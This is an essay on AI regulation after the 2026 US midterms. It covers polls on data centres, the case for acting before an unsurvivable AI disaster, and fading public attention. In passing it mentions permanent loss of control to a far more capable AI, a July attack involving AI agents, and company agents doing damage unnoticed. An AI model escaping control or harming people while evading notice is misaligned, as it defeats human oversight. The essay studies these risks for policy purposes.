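Many commentators treated the Democrats' victories on 3 November as a demand for AI regulation. The most quoted evidence was an exit poll. Crowell & Moring report that 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report the same total (23 per cent crucial, 33 per cent major), but they and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) say the question was about data centres alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers" and says they were not the most crucial issue.

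American broadcasters have long shared an exit poll, so these may all be reports of the same question. Because that question combined AI with data centres, its results can't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of losing control of AI.

Other polls suggest that electricity, water and noise mattered more. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed data centres in their communities. When researchers asked people to explain in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry.

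The opposition also began before the July attack. According to Goldman's *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (2025), data centres had already helped Democrats win elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia in November 2025. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the public was evenly split in September 2025 and had since moved to outright opposition.

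When pollsters asked people to choose among issues, few chose AI. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. This figure and the 56 per cent can both be accurate, because many people will agree that an issue mattered when a pollster names it, but few will pick it over the cost of living. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports that 16 per cent named AI as a policy priority in a September poll, more than double the share in December but far below the shares for jobs and the cost of living.

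Voters did want restrictions on data centres. They opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in those votes. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

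Persily argued, plausibly, that wider anxieties about AI had influenced how people saw data centres. AP cites a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But a legislator can satisfy most of the objections to a data centre by making its owner pay for electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect consumers from data centres' energy costs. Almost a month later, the frontier safety bills were still circulating without a consensus. The election may therefore have encouraged Congress to deal first with AI's frequent harms, such as higher monthly electricity bills.

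### When nobody can learn from the first disaster

Waiting for a disaster before writing rules is wasteful, but it has worked for steamboats, medicines and reactors because society could still learn from each accident. Society might not be able to do so after an AI disaster, and this is the most important limit on applying the historical pattern to AI.

Suppose a danger has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and good rules would cut that to 0.1 per cent. One society writes the rules at once, and another writes them only after its first disaster. If both can recover from disasters, then over 1,000 years the first society can expect one disaster and the second about two. Once the second society has written its rules, the two are equally safe.

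A society that waits for a disaster before acting cannot use what it learns if nobody survives. Its chance of surviving a century is 37 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the society that acted early. Over 1,000 years, the chances are 0.004 per cent and 37 per cent.

Most of the AI disasters that people fear would leave survivors and working governments. After an AI attack on a power grid, officials could hold an inquiry and legislators could pass a law, as they have after other disasters. Permanent loss of control to a system far more capable than today's is the exception. Between these cases, a catastrophe might leave people alive but damage the institutions that would have to respond, or involve the release of a dangerous model that nobody could recall.

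The historical record cannot include a disaster that nobody survived, so it makes learning from experience look more dependable than it would be for the worst dangers. For those dangers, regulators must act on theory, scenarios and small incidents with similar causes rather than wait for a disaster to learn from. The July attack was one such incident, and a government preparing for loss of control would have to treat it as seriously as other regulators treat a fatal accident.

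### Attention after the alarm

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in public attention. Experts know about a problem before the public cares. Then a dramatic event alarms people and makes them confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Interest falls as they learn how much a solution would cost them and become discouraged or bored, and eventually another problem takes its place. Downs thought this cycle likely when most people do not suffer from the problem, when its causes benefit many people or a powerful few, and when it stops being exciting. AI's catastrophic risks meet at least the first two conditions.

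The rise in flood insurance after a flood fades even though the danger remains. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that the number of policies in flooded American communities rose by about 9 per cent, then declined steadily to its old level within about nine years.

Companies also forget past disasters. The Baker panel wrote that time without an accident can breed complacency until people "forget to be afraid". BP's Macondo well blew out five years after the explosion at its Texas City refinery, so a recent disaster in one part of the company did not prevent one in another.

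The response to Texas City was better than the cycle would predict, but incomplete. ISHN's *US Chemical Safety Board report marks 20th anniversary* reports that after two decades the Board had closed all but one of its 26 recommendations. In the one still open, the Board asks OSHA to revise its process-safety rule. Companies and industry bodies had changed their practices, but OSHA had not changed the binding federal rule in the way the Board wanted.

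Institutions can keep working after the public loses interest. Downs noted that agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive it. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. It found that earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised to promote it. His *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) found that governments sometimes learn from such events but that the lessons can decay.

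AI incidents do not always fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because a developer may know about an incident long before anyone else. Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack and disclosed it. But when an AI company's agents do damage that nobody outside the company notices, the company can influence whether a focusing event occurs.

By December the public was still paying attention to AI, but the subject had shifted. Hearings that week were about whether the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy had helped Beijing obtain advanced chips. AP reported that the affair had increased the sense of urgency about AI in Congress. The affair also drew attention to chip exports, which have little to do with whether a developer can contain its own agents.

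A group called Irreplaceable is trying to keep attention on the technology itself with a campaign to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The freeze movement won eight of nine statewide votes in November 1982. It probably helped make arms control more popular, but Congress never enacted a freeze, and the movement had lost most of its prominence by the end of the decade.

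AI is developing quickly, so new incidents will probably keep occurring, which may prevent a similar decline. If most are minor, people may instead get used to them, as NASA's managers did with damaged O-rings. Permanent staff with a duty to study rare dangers would depend less on the news.

The table compares the patterns with the five differences. Its entries are judgments about how each mechanism works, since nobody has measured these effects for AI.

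| Pattern | New hazard | Fast-moving technology | No established regulator | Expertise in companies | Disputed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small harms crowd out large ones | Strengthens: there are no disaster figures to set against everyday ones | Little effect | Changes the form: legislators' agendas matter more than inspection targets | Strengthens: developers choose what to measure | Strengthens: people agree more easily about everyday harms |
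| People discount warnings | Strengthens, though more of the warnings will be wrong | Strengthens: a warning may concern a model already replaced | Strengthens: nobody has a duty to respond | Strengthens: some warnings never leave the company | Strengthens, though some doubts are reasonable |
| Promotion weakens safety | Little effect | Strengthens: governments fear falling behind | Changes the form: politicians promote the industry directly | Strengthens: officials rely on companies for facts | Strengthens: promoters can cite the lowest estimate |
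| Binding rules follow disasters | Reverses the advice to learn from accidents if nobody would survive the first | Weakens the remedy: a rule may fit an older model | Strengthens: new powers need a new law | Strengthens: companies may know of incidents first | Strengthens: a disaster can settle what forecasts cannot |
| Attention fades | Little effect | Weakens, unless people get used to frequent incidents | Strengthens: no permanent staff continue the work | Strengthens: outsiders may miss incidents that would renew concern | Little effect |
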